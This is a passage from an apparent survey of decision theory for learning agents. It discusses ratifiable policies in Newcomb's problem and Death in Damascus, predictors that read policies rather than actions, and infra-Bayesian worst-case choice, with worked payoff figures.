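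Bell and colleagues proved more generally that if a value-based learner's estimates become accurate and it increasingly picks the action that looks best, it can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, meaning one whose every action is among the best available to an agent that follows that policy. Ratifiability resembles Jeffrey's test for decisions, and always taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy here. The result may not hold if the learner stops experimenting. A learner that stops trying two-boxing early enough may keep taking one box because it never finds out that two-boxing pays more.

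They also proved that some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that picks whichever city looks better, apart from occasional experiments, can't do this, so it keeps changing its policy. Another common type of learner chooses less randomly over time. In simulations of a version where the two cities have different payoffs, it usually found the ratifiable policy if its randomness decreased slowly enough.

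The same learners would take one box under a different model of the predictor. Bell and colleagues point out that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy, and the chooser can't randomize unpredictably. This is an ordinary learning problem. With their prizes and an accuracy of 0.9, one-boxing pays 9 on average and two-boxing pays 6, so a learner that tries both will come to prefer one box. The learner's preference switches at an accuracy of 0.75, which is EDT's break-even point for these prizes. Against a predictor that reads the policy, two-boxing looks better to the learner at every level of accuracy.

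Bell and colleagues think the policy-reading version is more realistic for computer agents, since someone with a program's source code may know the probabilities it uses without knowing what it will do on a given occasion. They give the example of a self-driving car whose makers test careful against aggressive driving by choosing one at random each day. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, so the test may show that careful driving is worth the extra time. But once every such car is careful and people know it, some drivers will cut in front of them, and journeys will take longer than in the test, which measured the effect of careful driving while other drivers' expectations stayed the same.

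An agent can avoid this mistake by estimating the reward of whole policies instead of single actions. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such agents learn the policy with the highest evidential expected value. Aryal and colleagues' agent takes one box against an accurate predictor for the same reason.

### Recognizing a predictor in a single decision

An agent that plays many rounds could find out whether its policy affects the box. In Bell and colleagues' game, it could take one box 90 percent of the time for 1,000 rounds and then 10 percent of the time for another 1,000. The average reward for one-boxing would be about 9 in the first block and about 1 in the second. If it repeated the blocks in random order and got the same result, it would have good evidence that something was responding to its policy.

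Someone who faces the boxes only once can't make this comparison, and the outcome of a single choice is weak evidence of the predictor's reliability. A one-boxer is only about twice as likely to find the million with a 99 percent reliable predictor as they would be if a coin flip determined whether the box was filled. The evidence also comes too late to affect the choice.

None of the models has a rule for working out beforehand which situation the chooser is in. Wolpert and Benford describe two games without saying how a person could discover which one is being played. Di Lavore and colleagues write the accuracy into the program, and Aryal and colleagues give it to the agent. If they told their agent that α was 0.8 when a coin toss had decided whether to fill the box, it would take one box and average $5 instead of $6. If they told it that α was 0.5 when it was really 0.8, it would take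 both boxes and average $3 instead of $8. FDT has the same gap, because its user must supply the graph that connects the prediction to the decision procedure.

Infra-Bayesianism allows an agent to act without assigning probabilities to the possible accuracies, which might seem to offer a way round this. Suppose the agent knows only that α is between 0.5 and 1. Always taking one box averages $5 in the worst case, when α is 0.5, and always taking both averages $1 in the worst case, when α is 1. Tossing a coin to decide averages $5.50 at every α. No other policy guarantees as much, so the worst-case rule recommends tossing a coin.

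With the standard prizes, tossing a coin guarantees an average of $500,500, which is $500 more than the worst case for one-boxing. But if the predictor is perfect, someone who tosses a coin wins $499,500 less on average than a one-boxer. Few people would give up that much for the guarantee unless they were almost sure that the predictor had no skill, and the worst-case rule doesn't take such beliefs into account. The rule's advice to toss a coin also depends on knowing that whatever filled the box, skilled or not, belongs to the family of policy-readers in the model. Someone who faces the choice only once has to learn that from other evidence, such as the predictor's record or an account of how it works.
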